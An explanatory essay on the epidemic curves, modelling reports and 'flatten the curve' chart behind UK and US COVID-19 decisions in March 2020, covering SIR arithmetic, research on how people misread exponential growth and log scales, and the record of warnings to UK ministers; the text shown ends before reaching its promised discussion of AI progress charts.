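# Epidemic curves and modelling reports in the COVID-19 decisions of March 2020, and what they suggest about charts of AI progress

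## Epidemic growth and the bodies that advised governments

In March 2020 the UK and US governments changed course on COVID-19 within days. Early in the month the UK was still relying mainly on testing travellers and tracing their contacts. On 18 March ministers announced that schools in England would close, and on 23 March they announced a lockdown. On 16 March the White House asked people to avoid gatherings of more than ten, and many US states closed schools, bars and restaurants that week. By then scientists had been giving numerical warnings for weeks, with little effect.

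How much a chart and a report contributed to the reversal is unclear, though popular accounts often credit them with it. The chart, known by the slogan "flatten the curve", shows a tall epidemic wave next to a low, wide one. The report is *Report 9*, which Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published on 16 March. Officials had already seen many of the numbers in February. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, also told the UK's public inquiry in 2023, in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, that the report's call for drastic measures reflected a decision the government had in essence taken the day before. The influence of the chart and the report matters to people who hope that charts of fast progress in artificial intelligence will prompt governments to act.

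Both documents rely on the epidemic curve, a graph of new infections, cases, deaths or occupied beds over time. The arithmetic behind such curves is simple, and much of the debate in early 2020 depended on it.

### How fast an epidemic grows

The central quantity in epidemic growth is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Its starting value, R0, applies when nobody is immune and nothing has been done to slow the spread. R then changes as people become immune or change their behaviour. The epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. R depends on how often people meet, how likely a meeting is to pass the virus on, and how long an infected person stays infectious, so R0 is not a constant of the virus. Boumans (2021), in *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, stresses that R measures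 how a pathogen behaves within a society, and that laws, habits and social norms all affect it. In late January 2020 the Imperial team estimated that R0 for COVID-19 was most likely between 2 and 3, and in March it used 2.4 as its main value.

R counts infections per person, not per day. Speed also depends on the generation time, the average gap between a person's own infection and the infections that person causes, which the Imperial team took to be 6.5 days. If R stays constant and above 1, new infections rise by the same percentage every day. This is exponential growth. With a daily growth rate r, infections multiply by exp(rt) in t days, and the doubling time is

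T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r.

A doubling time of four days means r = 0.173, or about 19% more infections each day. On 20 March 2020, the British government's committee of epidemic modellers put the country's doubling time at three to five days, and Ferguson's own estimate was about four.

At that pace, 100 new infections a day become about 1,100 a day after two weeks and 12,800 after four. The daily count doubles in the last four days, so it looks manageable for most of the month. R alone does not show this rise, since it has the same value at 100 infections a day as at 12,800.

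Hospital admissions also lag behind infections. Ferguson and colleagues assumed about five days from infection to symptoms and another five from symptoms to a hospital bed. If infections double every four days, they grow between five- and sixfold in those ten days, so today's admissions reflect a much smaller epidemic than the current one. Because of the same delay, a measure that starts today will barely affect admissions for over a week.

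### Why growth ends

An epidemic cannot double for ever, because it uses up the people it can infect. The standard model goes back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick, who, as Boumans recounts, assumed that everybody starts out equally susceptible and that one infection gives complete immunity. Write S for the share of the population still susceptible, I for the share now infectious, and z for the share who have been through the infection and have recovered or died. In its simplest form the model is

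dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dz/dt = γI

where β is the rate at which infectious people pass the virus on and γ is the rate at which they stop being infectious. In this model R0 = β/γ, and at any later time R = R0 × S. Infections stop rising when R0 × S has fallen to 1, which happens once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the virus. For R0 = 2.4 that share is 58%.

The epidemic does not stop there, though. It peaks there, with more people infectious than at any other time, and they go on infecting others in shrinking numbers. To find where it ends, divide the first equation by the third. This gives dS/dz = −R0 S, so S = exp(−R0 z). At the end nobody is infectious, which means that everyone is either still susceptible or counted in z, and S = 1 − z. Put together, these give the final-size equation:

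z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

The unknown appears on both sides of the equation, so the easy way to solve it is to guess a value and feed each result back in. With R0 = 2.4, a guess of 0.80 gives 0.853, then 0.871, then 0.876, and the sequence settles just below 0.88. If left alone, an epidemic with this R0 infects about 88% of the population.

Ferguson and colleagues got 81% from the same R0. The equation assumes that everyone mixes at random. CovidSim, the Imperial simulation program, placed its simulated people in households, schools and workplaces, where an infectious person often meets people who have already had the virus. This probably explains most of the difference. The difference matters little for the argument because, according to Ferguson, every model the government's advisers used would have given 80% or more for an R0 of 2.5 or higher.

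### Where half a million deaths comes from

Estimating deaths from infections requires the infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people, including those without symptoms, who die. The IFR is hard to know early in an outbreak because deaths are fairly visible but mild infections are not. The share of *confirmed cases* who die can therefore be many times higher than the IFR. On 23 January 2020 a World Health Organization committee reported that 4% of Chinese cases were dying, but this figure did not establish the IFR.

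The Imperial team used evacuation flights to estimate how many infections in Wuhan were going undetected. Between 29 January and 8 February, twelve flights took foreign citizens home from the city, and the receiving countries tested everyone on board, with or without symptoms. From the share who tested positive, the team estimated that about 1% of Wuhan's population was infected at the peak. Comparison with official case counts suggested that the authorities were detecting only about 1 infection in 19 (range 1 in 10 to 1 in 35). The team had estimated that 18% of detected cases were fatal. Adjusting for undetected infections gave an infection fatality ratio of 0.8 to 0.9%, which the team published on 10 February. By March it had refined the figure to 0.7% for China and, because the British population is older, 0.9% for the UK (range 0.4 to 1.4%). SAGE, the government's scientific advisory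 group, did not accept a value of 1% for planning until late February.

The rest is multiplication. The UK had about 67 million people, and 80% of them is 53.6 million.

| IFR | Deaths if 80% of the UK is infected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 54,000 |
| 0.4% | about 214,000 |
| 0.9% | about 482,000 |
| 1.0% | about 536,000 |
| 1.4% | about 750,000 |

Anyone with an R0, an IFR and the size of the population could calculate the figure of half a million deaths on paper, without a large simulation, and Ferguson does so in a few lines. The calculation also shows that the IFR was the input worth arguing about. Raising the share of people infected from 80% to the 88% given by the simple equation increases the death toll by a tenth, while lowering the IFR from 1% to 0.1% cuts it by 90%, to about 50,000. At that level, as Ferguson notes, letting a flattened epidemic run its course becomes a much more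 viable policy.

The IFR also depends on the age and health of the people who catch the virus and on the treatment they get. An IFR of 0.9% assumes that hospitals keep working. If they run out of beds, more of the people infected will die, and the estimate of half a million deaths will be too low.

### What extra beds buy

One response to such numbers is to expand surge capacity, the number of hospital or intensive care beds available after emergency expansion. If a country triples its beds while the number of patients doubles every four days, the extra beds delay overflow by log2(3) ≈ 1.58 doublings, or about 6.3 days. Ten times the beds would delay it by about 13 days.

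Slowing the spread does more. If people cut their contacts enough to stretch the doubling time to eight days, tripling the beds gains nearly 13 days, and every other deadline moves back too. The example holds only while growth is exponential. Tripling the beds would be enough if demand peaked below three times the original capacity, but in March 2020 Ferguson and colleagues projected that demand in an uncontrolled epidemic would peak at over 30 times the supply of critical care beds.

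### Slowing an epidemic or reversing it

With no vaccine, governments had to rely on non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), such as isolating the sick or closing schools, to reduce infectious contact. They could aim for mitigation, which slows an epidemic and lowers its peak without bringing R below 1, or suppression, which brings R below 1 and keeps it there so that infections fall.

According to the final-size equation, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.4 infects 88% of people without any measures, but 58% if measures cut R0 to 1.5 and stay in force until the wave has passed. That is also the share at which infections no longer grow once R0 returns to 2.4, so people can go back to normal life without the epidemic returning. Weaker measures infect more people than this. But measures can also be too strong for a mitigation strategy, because they leave so many people susceptible that a second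 wave follows when the measures end. An Imperial paper for SAGE of 25 February, which Ferguson quotes, warned that measures which are too effective "merely push all transmission to the period after they are lifted".

But if 58% of 67 million people are infected, an infection fatality rate of 0.9% still means about 350,000 deaths. Mitigation can reduce that number only by shifting infections away from the old and the ill, who are most likely to die.

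Suppression avoids most of these deaths, but it has to block a share 1 − 1/R0 of transmission, which is half if R0 is 2, 58% if it is 2.4, and three quarters if it is 4. Because few people become immune, the epidemic can restart whenever the measures end. Ferguson and colleagues therefore expected that countries would have to keep the measures up, at least on and off, until a vaccine arrived, which they thought would take at least 12 to 18 months. British pandemic plans had never included such a strategy.

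Mitigation and suppression also call for different timing. Mitigation measures work best at a chosen moment, preferably about a month before the peak according to Ferguson, so a government that waits may be acting sensibly. Suppression is always better started earlier, because if infections double every four days, a week's delay more than triples them. Whether the UK was late in early March therefore depends partly on which it was attempting.

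### Scenarios and forecasts

The figure of half a million deaths came from a scenario, a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, rather than a forecast of what was expected to happen. Ferguson describes the difference as one between "What if" and "What will" questions. Epidemic modellers seldom forecast more than a few weeks ahead, because people and governments change what they do. This scenario assumed that neither the government nor the public would react at all, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely. They included it because one cannot say how many lives a measure saves without a figure for doing nothing.

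A scenario is hard to check once a government acts on it, because its assumptions no longer hold and the number of deaths that follow can't be used to test it. Researchers can still test the inputs, such as the infection fatality rate, and the scenarios whose assumptions were close to what people did.

### Who advised whom

In the UK, decisions lay with the prime minister and other ministers, who met in an emergency committee called COBR. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, advised them on the science. (Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy and have their own chief medical officers.) Vallance chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), with Whitty as co-chair, from its first meeting on the virus on 22 January 2020. The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2,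 2A, 2B, 2C*, describes SAGE as a single source of scientific advice, which offered a consensus view across disciplines and did not make policy. A separate group of modellers, SPI-M-O, reported to SAGE and compared the work of at least two independent teams on each question. Ferguson sat on both bodies but never had a meeting or discussion with a minister during the pandemic. An epidemic curve from his team at Imperial would normally pass through both committees, and then through Vallance or Whitty, before it reached ministers. In Ferguson's account, SAGE worked without clearly stated policy goals and heard little from COBR about what ministers were trying to achieve.

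In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, tracked the epidemic and issued guidance. The White House Coronavirus Task Force, which Vice President Mike Pence led from late February, brought health officials together and advised President Donald Trump. But state governors and local officials held most of the power to close schools and businesses.

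## The "flatten the curve" chart and how people read it

The "flatten the curve" chart first appeared in the CDC's *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007), which advised states and towns on how to slow a flu pandemic in the months before a vaccine. The chart plots daily cases against days since the first case. A tall, early curve shows an outbreak without measures to slow it, and a low, late curve shows an outbreak with them. The numbers 1 to 3 mark the goals of the measures, which were to delay the growth in cases to allow time for a vaccine, to lower the peak, and to reduce the total number of cases.

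The CDC called the last goal, reducing the number of people infected, "a primary goal of pandemic planning". It expected lower transmission to achieve all three goals at once. In the text next to the chart, it also explained that it expected peak demand for intensive care and ventilators to far exceed supply, but the chart itself had no line for hospital capacity.

Nobody seems to know who drew the "flatten the curve" chart. Mark Wilson of the magazine Fast Company, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Story Behind the Coronavirus ‘Flatten the Curve’ Chart*, asked around at the CDC and found no one who remembered. A later CDC version kept the goal of fewer cases overall.

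### From a planning document to a slogan

In late February 2020 Rosamund Pearce, a data visualisation journalist, redrew the chart for The Economist's briefing on the spread of the virus beyond China, *Covid-19 is now in 50 countries, and things will get worse* (2020). Pearce stayed close to the CDC's shapes but, as Boumans notes, changed the colours and left out the numbered goals. The article listed a lower total number of infections as the second benefit of flattening the curve. But the chart soon circulated without the article, and anyone who saw only the chart would see a lower, later peak but nothing about total infections.

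Drew Harris, who teaches population health at Thomas Jefferson University, then posted an adaptation on Twitter with a dotted line for the capacity of the health care system. According to PhillyVoice (2020), Harris had long taught students that infections must stay below hospital capacity to save the most lives. His post also went further than The Economist's chart by saying that control measures "may only delay cases, not prevent" them. IDSC's *Why the Flatten-the-Curve Chart Worked* quotes him describing the benefit of delay as the difference between an intensive care bed and "the parking lot tent".

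In New Zealand, the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles saw Harris's post and thought it didn't tell people what they could do. She and the cartoonist Toby Morris made an animated version, released on 9 March, that switches between a tall curve with a person who says "whatever" and a low curve with a careful person who washes their hands and stays home when sick. Morris replaced red and blue, which people in many countries associate with political parties, and drew a hospital with a "full" sign. In a later paper about their work, Wiles and Morris report over 10 million impressions on Twitter within three days. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so the figure doesn't show how many people saw the animation or whether it persuaded them. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern used the animation at a national press conference on 14 March.

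| Version | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, 2007 | Two curves and three numbered goals | Hospital capacity |
| Pearce, February 2020 | New colours and a mass readership | The numbered goals, including fewer total cases |
| Harris, February 2020 | A line for health system capacity | Any claim that measures prevent cases |
| Wiles and Morris, March 2020 | Animation, everyday actions, a full hospital | Any statement about total cases |

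### Whether a flatter curve means fewer infections

On a chart of daily infections, the area under the curve is the total number of people infected. Designers therefore chose, knowingly or not, whether the two curves would cover the same area. Baryon's *Data visualization in a time of pandemic* compares several versions. The areas look about equal in the New Zealand animation, but in a chart the news site Vox published on 10 March, the lower curve covers far less area than the upper one.

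Public explanations also differed on whether flattening the curve would reduce the total number of infections. At the White House on 10 March, Anthony Fauci, the leading infectious disease expert at the National Institutes of Health, said flattening would mean fewer people infected and ultimately fewer deaths. New England Public Media (2020) broadcast his remarks the next day. Later that month, Medical Xpress (2020) wrote that a flatter curve assumes the same number of infections over a longer period.

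In the standard epidemic model, Fauci was right if the measures last. If they cut R0 from 2.4 to 1.5, the area under the lower curve should be about two thirds of the area under the taller one. Harris's warning applies if the measures end early and a second wave follows. Even then, the delay may save lives if a vaccine or a better treatment arrives first.

Whether the chart shows equal areas under the two curves affects what a reader thinks the measures are for. If the areas are equal, the same number of people catch the virus either way, and staying at home saves only those who would have died because there was no hospital bed for them. A healthy reader in a town with a half-empty hospital might reasonably conclude that there was no hurry to stay at home.

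### What the picture leaves out

The best-known versions have no numbers on their axes, so a reader cannot tell how high the peak is, how many beds there are, or whether the wave lasts two months or two years. MEGL (2020), a mathematics laboratory at George Mason University, pointed out in a poster that the line for hospital capacity is drawn against a vertical axis that counts infections. Placing the line correctly requires knowing what share of infected people need a bed and how long they stay, and both were uncertain in early March. The laboratory proposed plotting hospitalisations instead.

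Without numbers, whoever draws the chart can put the line wherever it looks right, and in the popular versions the lower curve fits beneath it or nearly so. The standard model gives an idea of how hard that would have been. Dividing its equation for infectious people by its equation for susceptible people gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS), where R is the reproduction number at the start of the wave. It follows that I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R. Infections peak when S = 1/R, so the share of the population infectious at the peak is

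I_max = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

In the standard SIR model, about 22% of the population is infected at the peak when R is 2.4, and about 6% when R is 1.5. Measures that cut R from 2.4 to 1.5 would therefore lower the peak by a factor of about 3.5. But Ferguson and colleagues projected that an uncontrolled epidemic would need over 30 times the available critical care beds. Lowering the peak by a factor of 30 requires an R of about 1.13, which means blocking 53% of transmission, close to the 58% that would stop the epidemic from growing.

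Such a wave would also be very long. With the Imperial team's generation time of 6.5 days, infections would stay above half their peak for nearly six months. Fewer than a quarter of the population would have caught the virus by the end, so once the measures stopped, each infected person would again infect nearly two others. Extra beds or better protection for the old would improve these figures somewhat. But on a chart drawn to scale, the capacity line would lie almost on the horizontal axis, and the low hill beneath it would be nearly flat.

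The smooth fall on the right of each curve can also mislead. In the model, it comes from immunity. But Boumans argues that too few people had become immune in 2020 to explain the declines that countries saw, and that these came mainly from changes in policy and behaviour. The bell shape may have encouraged politicians to believe that the wave would subside by itself. Pearce told Fast Company that people easily mistake such a diagram for a precise prediction because "once you've drawn these shapes, they look authoritative".

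The chart also doesn't show a date by which measures must begin. It omits the CDC planning document's recommendation to start before explosive growth and its warning that people might tire of measures that started too soon. It also omits the document's statement that the evidence for choosing among strategies was very limited.

The chart illustrated mitigation, the strategy that the UK abandoned in mid-March. The chart's lower curve turns down only when enough people have been infected, whereas a chart of suppression would show infections falling soon after measures begin. The Economist's article mentioned that the curve slopes down once R is below 1, but its chart didn't show this.

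Wiles and Morris drew a second animation, "Stop the spread", within days of their first, "Flatten the curve", after reading a paper in The Lancet by the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and colleagues. In its three scenes, cases overwhelm the hospitals, a strong collective response eliminates the virus, or people relax too early and cases surge back. It gained over a million impressions, about a tenth as many as "Flatten the curve". New Zealand moved from mitigation to elimination on 23 March, and the authors think the second animation helped the public there understand the new policy. "Flatten the curve" had presented a case for slowing the virus, which supports some measures but does not obviously support a lockdown meant to reverse its spread.

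### Who saw the chart and what they believed

Some admirers thought the chart worked because it was vague. Abigail Weinberg of Mother Jones, quoted in FlowingData (2020), called it "a work of the imagination" and said it was effective because it fell somewhere between art and science. Her claim is about how well the chart persuaded people, which hardly anybody measured.

Li and Molder (2021), communication researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, traced the chart's path from the CDC to Twitter in a study in *Public Understanding of Science*. They also surveyed a representative sample of 500 American adults in July and August 2020. Hamilton (2021) reports the results in *‘Flatten the curve’ was everywhere, but it didn’t change people’s pandemic attitudes*. About 74% had seen the chart. More than 70% of respondents said they were very likely to keep their distance from others, but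 only about 40% thought such measures could bring the pandemic under control. People who had seen the chart did not differ on either point from people who had not.

One difference was that people who knew the chart gave answers about whether the pandemic was controllable that depended less on how much they trusted scientists. Li and Molder suggest that the chart helped them reach their own conclusions. This is possible, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the chart caused the difference or whether the people who remembered it were already different.

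The main result is also weaker evidence that the chart failed than it looks. Only about 130 of the 500 had not seen the chart, so a comparison with the other 370 could easily miss a difference of less than about nine percentage points. By the summer, those 130 had also lived through months of distancing rules and news coverage that made the same argument. Li gives the timing as a reason for caution, and adds that the chart's popularity is strong evidence of its importance. But many of the people who passed the chart on may have already agreed with it. A better test would have been to show the chart to some people and not to others in early March, before most had made up their minds.

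### Why people misjudge exponential growth

The chart does not show how quickly a small number of cases becomes a large one, which is the feature of early 2020 that people find hardest to imagine. Psychologists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s and call it exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it were linear. If cases double every three days, there are 32 times as many after 15 days. Someone who expects the same number of new cases in each three-day period would predict only six times as many.

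*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reviews earlier research on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. People show this bias when they forecast abstract numbers and when they forecast the spread of duckweed over a pond. It persists when researchers pay for correct answers, and among people with mathematical training. Those who understand exponential growth least are often especially confident in their forecasts.

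Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020, while US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases for each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals, but their guesses for the early days were higher, which suggests that they missed the acceleration rather than thinking the epidemic was smaller throughout.

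To test a remedy, the second study had a random half of its participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that US cases kept doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the other half's, though still less than the real numbers did. They also supported social distancing more (p = 0.019).

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half gave their answer at once. The other half first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times as high as those of the first group, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). A statistical analysis linked the greater support to the higher estimates.

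Two p-values of about 0.02 are moderate evidence that the exercise changed people's opinions. The evidence that it changed their estimates is much stronger, which matters to anyone who hopes to warn people with numbers. Both groups in the third study had all the facts they needed to make the estimates. Most people who hear a doubling time apparently do not work out the doublings themselves and need someone to take them through the steps, which a curve without numbers cannot do.

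The remedy may not be dependable either. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, note that explaining the bias to people helped in these studies but failed in another, where stating growth as a doubling time instead of a percentage worked better. Lammers and colleagues point out that most earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed, and suspect that theirs succeeded because the virus was close at hand and constantly in the news.

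### Linear and logarithmic scales

As real data accumulated, newspapers had to choose a scale for plotting them. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 0 to 2,500 cases is as tall as the one from 2,500 to 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the one from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears on a logarithmic scale as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate, and the line bends only when that rate changes. Readers can also compare a country with 100 cases to one with 10,000 and see whether the first is following the same path as the second.

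The Financial Times, The Guardian and The New York Times all published logarithmic charts. Tableau's *Visualizing COVID-19* singles out John Burn-Murdoch's daily charts for the Financial Times. The New York Times explained that the scale helps readers see exponential growth. The Washington Post, Vox and most daily trackers in the Canadian press used linear scales. But officials in Ontario and British Columbia presented logarithmic charts at press conferences.

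Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, tested whether ordinary readers could understand such graphs. In an experiment that began on 18 April 2020, 2,074 US residents were randomly assigned to see a graph of total American deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They first answered questions about their worries and policy preferences, and then said in which of two periods deaths had risen more. Finally, they answered a similar question about an invented disease, so that knowledge of the news could not help them.

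Melnik-Leroy and colleagues later tested a wider range of tasks. They showed 95 students in Vilnius graphs of made-up daily case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, and asked them to read values and judge where a curve was heading.

| Task | Study | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which period had more US deaths | Romano and colleagues | 84% | 41% |
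| Answer a similar question for an invented disease | Romano and colleagues | 92% | 10% |
| Read the number of cases on one day | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 95% | 42% |
| Say whether the gap between two countries grew | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third will follow | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues | 60% | 96% |

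Many people read the logarithmic axis as if it were linear. A point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on that axis represents about 300, but a common answer was 500.

The last row of the table reverses the pattern. Czech cases in that graph were still low, like Finland's, but were growing like Spain's. The low numbers hid the resemblance to Spain on a linear scale, but the parallel slopes showed it on a logarithmic scale. Early in an epidemic, the judgement that matters for a country with few cases is whether it is a few weeks behind a country with many.

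People were still not good at predicting numbers with the logarithmic scale. The students overestimated future cases with it and underestimated them with the linear one. Romano and colleagues asked people to predict the number of deaths a week ahead and counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the 95% range of a statistical forecast. About 41% of people were accurate with the linear graph and 30% with the logarithmic one. Those who saw the logarithmic graph tended to guess too high.

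### Whether the scale changes opinions

Romano and colleagues conclude that the scale also changes what policies people want, but their results support this much less well than they support the effect on understanding. In a randomised experiment, the simple difference between the groups estimates the effect of the graph. Here those differences were close to zero for closing businesses, how long to keep them closed, wearing masks and a tax to pay for masks. For example, viewers of the linear graph wanted businesses to stay closed 2.3 days longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

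The gap grew to between 15 and 17 days and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables. They measured several of these after showing the graph, including how worried people were and whether they had read the graph correctly. Adjusting for such variables undoes the random assignment. Most viewers of the logarithmic graph misread it, while the few who misread the linear graph were probably unusual people, so we learn little about the effect of the scale by comparing the two sets. The adjusted results were also mixed, since the linear group wanted longer closures but supported closing businesses less. Romano and colleagues suggest reasons for this, which they call conjecture. They also cite a study by Ryan and Evers, run a week after theirs, that did find an effect of scale on policy preferences.

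A Canadian experiment found no effect from a graph's scale. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) interviewed 2,500 people between 3 and 5 April 2020, with quotas for age, gender, language and province. One group saw Canada's total cases on a linear scale, another saw them on a logarithmic scale, and a control group saw no graph. All three rated their support for the instruction to stay at home from 0 to 10, and said when they expected nearly everyone to be back at work. The answers were essentially the same in all three groups, so seeing a graph at all made no difference.

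But 54% of these Canadians gave the stay-at-home order the maximum score of 10, which left little room for any graph to raise support. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people may already have held firm views, or may have seen so many such graphs that they learned nothing from one more. Either explanation would limit the finding to a public already convinced by the crisis, and neither applies well to February, when few people in Canada, Britain or the United States had yet changed how they lived.

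These experiments all tested members of the public or students, not ministers. Expertise would not necessarily have protected a minister from the same mistakes. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that computer science students read the graphs no better than language students until they had a short lesson, and they cite work in which professional ecologists misread logarithmic graphs. Lammers and colleagues believe that President Trump showed exponential growth bias by dwelling on how few cases the country had, but a politician's public reassurances are poor evidence of what that politician understands. A minister also has advisers in the room to interpret a chart and, unlike someone rating a policy from 0 to 10 in an online survey, has to weigh it against the harm done by closing schools and businesses. Fauci and Ardern used the curve in March to explain measures to the public, which does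 not establish that the chart had helped to persuade either of them.

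## Warnings to the UK government from January to 12 March 2020

Advisers to the British government had numbers from mid-January 2020, and by 10 March they had given officials estimates of the fatality rate, hospital demand and deaths per day. This record does not fit well with a popular account of March 2020, in which scientists warned the government in words for weeks and it acted only when somebody gave it numbers.

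Much of this record comes from Ferguson's witness statement, one participant's account written three years after the events. He had an interest in showing that his team gave good warning. But he quotes emails and minutes from the time and reports facts that don't flatter him, including that he did not press for suppression before 13 March.

### The first estimates from Wuhan

On 13 January Thailand reported the first case outside China. Wuhan had reported only 41 cases by then, and the Imperial team thought it unlikely that one of so few people would have turned up abroad. They estimated the chance that an infected person in Wuhan would take an international flight, and divided the number of cases found abroad by that chance. On 17 January, with three cases abroad, they published an estimate of about 1,700 cases in the city (range 400 to 4,500), which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 570.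 Five days later, with seven cases abroad, they estimated 4,000.

On 23 January the team sent its estimate of R0 to the UK government and the World Health Organization. On 28 January Ferguson told a government advisory committee on respiratory viruses that Chinese cases seemed to be doubling every three to four days. Within about two weeks, the government's advisers had a rough idea of the outbreak's size and growth rate.

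On 29 January Whitty asked Ferguson and John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), what could postpone an epidemic wave in the UK. A few days later Ferguson suggested that the UK and the EU might gain three weeks if they both stopped all travel to and from China. Both modellers thought that British measures alone would gain very little time.

### A month to adopt a fatality rate

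These early estimates did not show how deadly the virus was. The Imperial team published its first IFR estimate, 0.8 to 0.9%, on 10 February, and SAGE and SPI-M-O discussed it the same week. According to Ferguson, the figure made them more concerned. But some participants doubted that it was reliable or would apply to the UK, and did not want to depend on one group's estimate. SPI-M-O first mentioned the IFR in a consensus statement on 17 February, which described estimating it as "difficult" and left out Imperial's number.

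SAGE accepted an IFR of 1% as a planning assumption for the NHS on 26 or 27 February (Ferguson gives both dates). On Sunday 1 March, modellers from Imperial, Oxford and LSHTM met NHS leaders for three hours to settle the other figures that hospitals needed. They agreed to assume that 8% of infected people would need hospital care and that 15% of those patients would need intensive care. After this meeting, SPI-M-O began to quote an IFR of 0.5 to 1%. LSHTM had estimated the lower figure using data from an outbreak on the cruise ship Diamond Princess. SAGE agreed to the planning figures in principle on 3 March and signed them off on 10 March, a month after Imperial's first estimate.

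Ferguson describes the wait for SAGE's first acceptance as a three-week delay, although it was just over two weeks, and calls it "clearly regrettable in retrospect". Some caution was reasonable, because the estimate relied on a dozen evacuation flights and on assumptions about how long infected people test positive. But a more precise figure was worth waiting for only if it could have changed what the government should do. By late February Ferguson was confident that hospital demand would exceed normal capacity several times over even with an IFR of about 0.4%, the bottom of his team's range. The second group's estimate, when it arrived, was about half of Imperial's and still implied more than 250,000 deaths if the virus spread unchecked.

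### What "reasonable worst case" meant to its readers

The government used these figures in its reasonable worst case, the severe but plausible scenario on which it based its planning. How likely such a scenario is matters a great deal to a minister deciding whether to close schools, but much less to planners deciding how many beds or ventilators to prepare.

On 3 March SAGE recorded that the share of people infected and the IFR were both likely to be lower than in the reasonable worst case. Ferguson disagreed about the IFR and told several meetings that 1% was the likely value. He thinks the label "reasonable worst case" may have led people in government to believe the epidemic would probably be milder than the models projected, and that this may have delayed action, but he does not know in detail how they understood the figures.

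Later antibody studies put the IFR of the first British wave at between 0.9% and about 1.6%, depending partly on whether they counted deaths in care homes, so the "worst case" IFR was close to the actual rate or even a little low. But the assumption that 8% of infected people would need hospital care was pessimistic, as the share turned out to be about 3%. In mid-March the modellers lowered it to 4.4% but doubled the share of hospital patients expected to need intensive care to 30%, so the expected share of infected people needing intensive care barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. A minister who heard only that the figures were a worst case could not have known which of them were likely to be too high.

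The scenario also had no dates. It assumed that 95% of cases in an uncontrolled epidemic would fall within nine weeks around the peak, but gave no estimate of when the peak would come. The government's action plan, published on 3 March, still discussed what would happen "if" the virus began to spread within the UK.

### The inquiry's verdict on February

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, which its chair, Hallett, published in November 2025, calls February 2020 "a lost month". Hallett found that all four UK governments seriously failed to appreciate the risk and respond urgently. Yet they knew that in the reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population and kill a very large number of people. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the governments failed partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared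 for a pandemic.

Graham Medley, the LSHTM professor who co-chaired SPI-M-O, similarly told the inquiry that it was clear as early as February that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS, and that civil servants would have known of this concern (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

If these findings are right, the governments had an alarming number in February and did not act as though they believed it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* also concludes that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the four governments did and failed to do. That claim is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what a faster start could have achieved. Ferguson thinks the measures in place in February never had much chance of keeping the virus out or even of slowing its arrival significantly.

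### Modelling for a strategy already chosen

SAGE first discussed community-wide measures for the UK on 13 February. The papers covered closing schools and universities, restricting mass gatherings and wearing masks, all as ways to delay the peak of an epidemic. Nobody had asked the modellers how to bring R below 1.

On 21 February, after doctors in northern Italy found a cluster of local infections, Ferguson wrote to Whitty and Vallance that they should assume the virus was already spreading in the UK. He worried that without a plan the country would be "bounced" into copying Italy's stay-at-home order, which he then thought unsustainable and very costly. He wanted to replace containment, the attempt to keep the virus out, with planned mitigation, the strategy that the government would abandon three weeks later. Whitty was less alarmed. He did not accept that local spread was inevitable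 and thought it was too early to talk about ending containment.

Ferguson's team presented its first modelling of combined measures to SAGE on 25 February. The paper covered four measures, each lasting six months:

- closing schools and universities
- isolating people with symptoms at home for 7 days
- isolating the other members of their households for 14 days
- cutting contacts at work by 25%, and contacts outside home, school and work by 75%

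The team found that strong combinations of measures might bring R below 1. SAGE accepted this and recorded that such an effect was realistic in the UK. But the team presented its results only as numbers of people with symptoms, because its estimates of hospital demand and deaths were not ready. Ferguson believes the participants knew roughly how many deaths those numbers implied.

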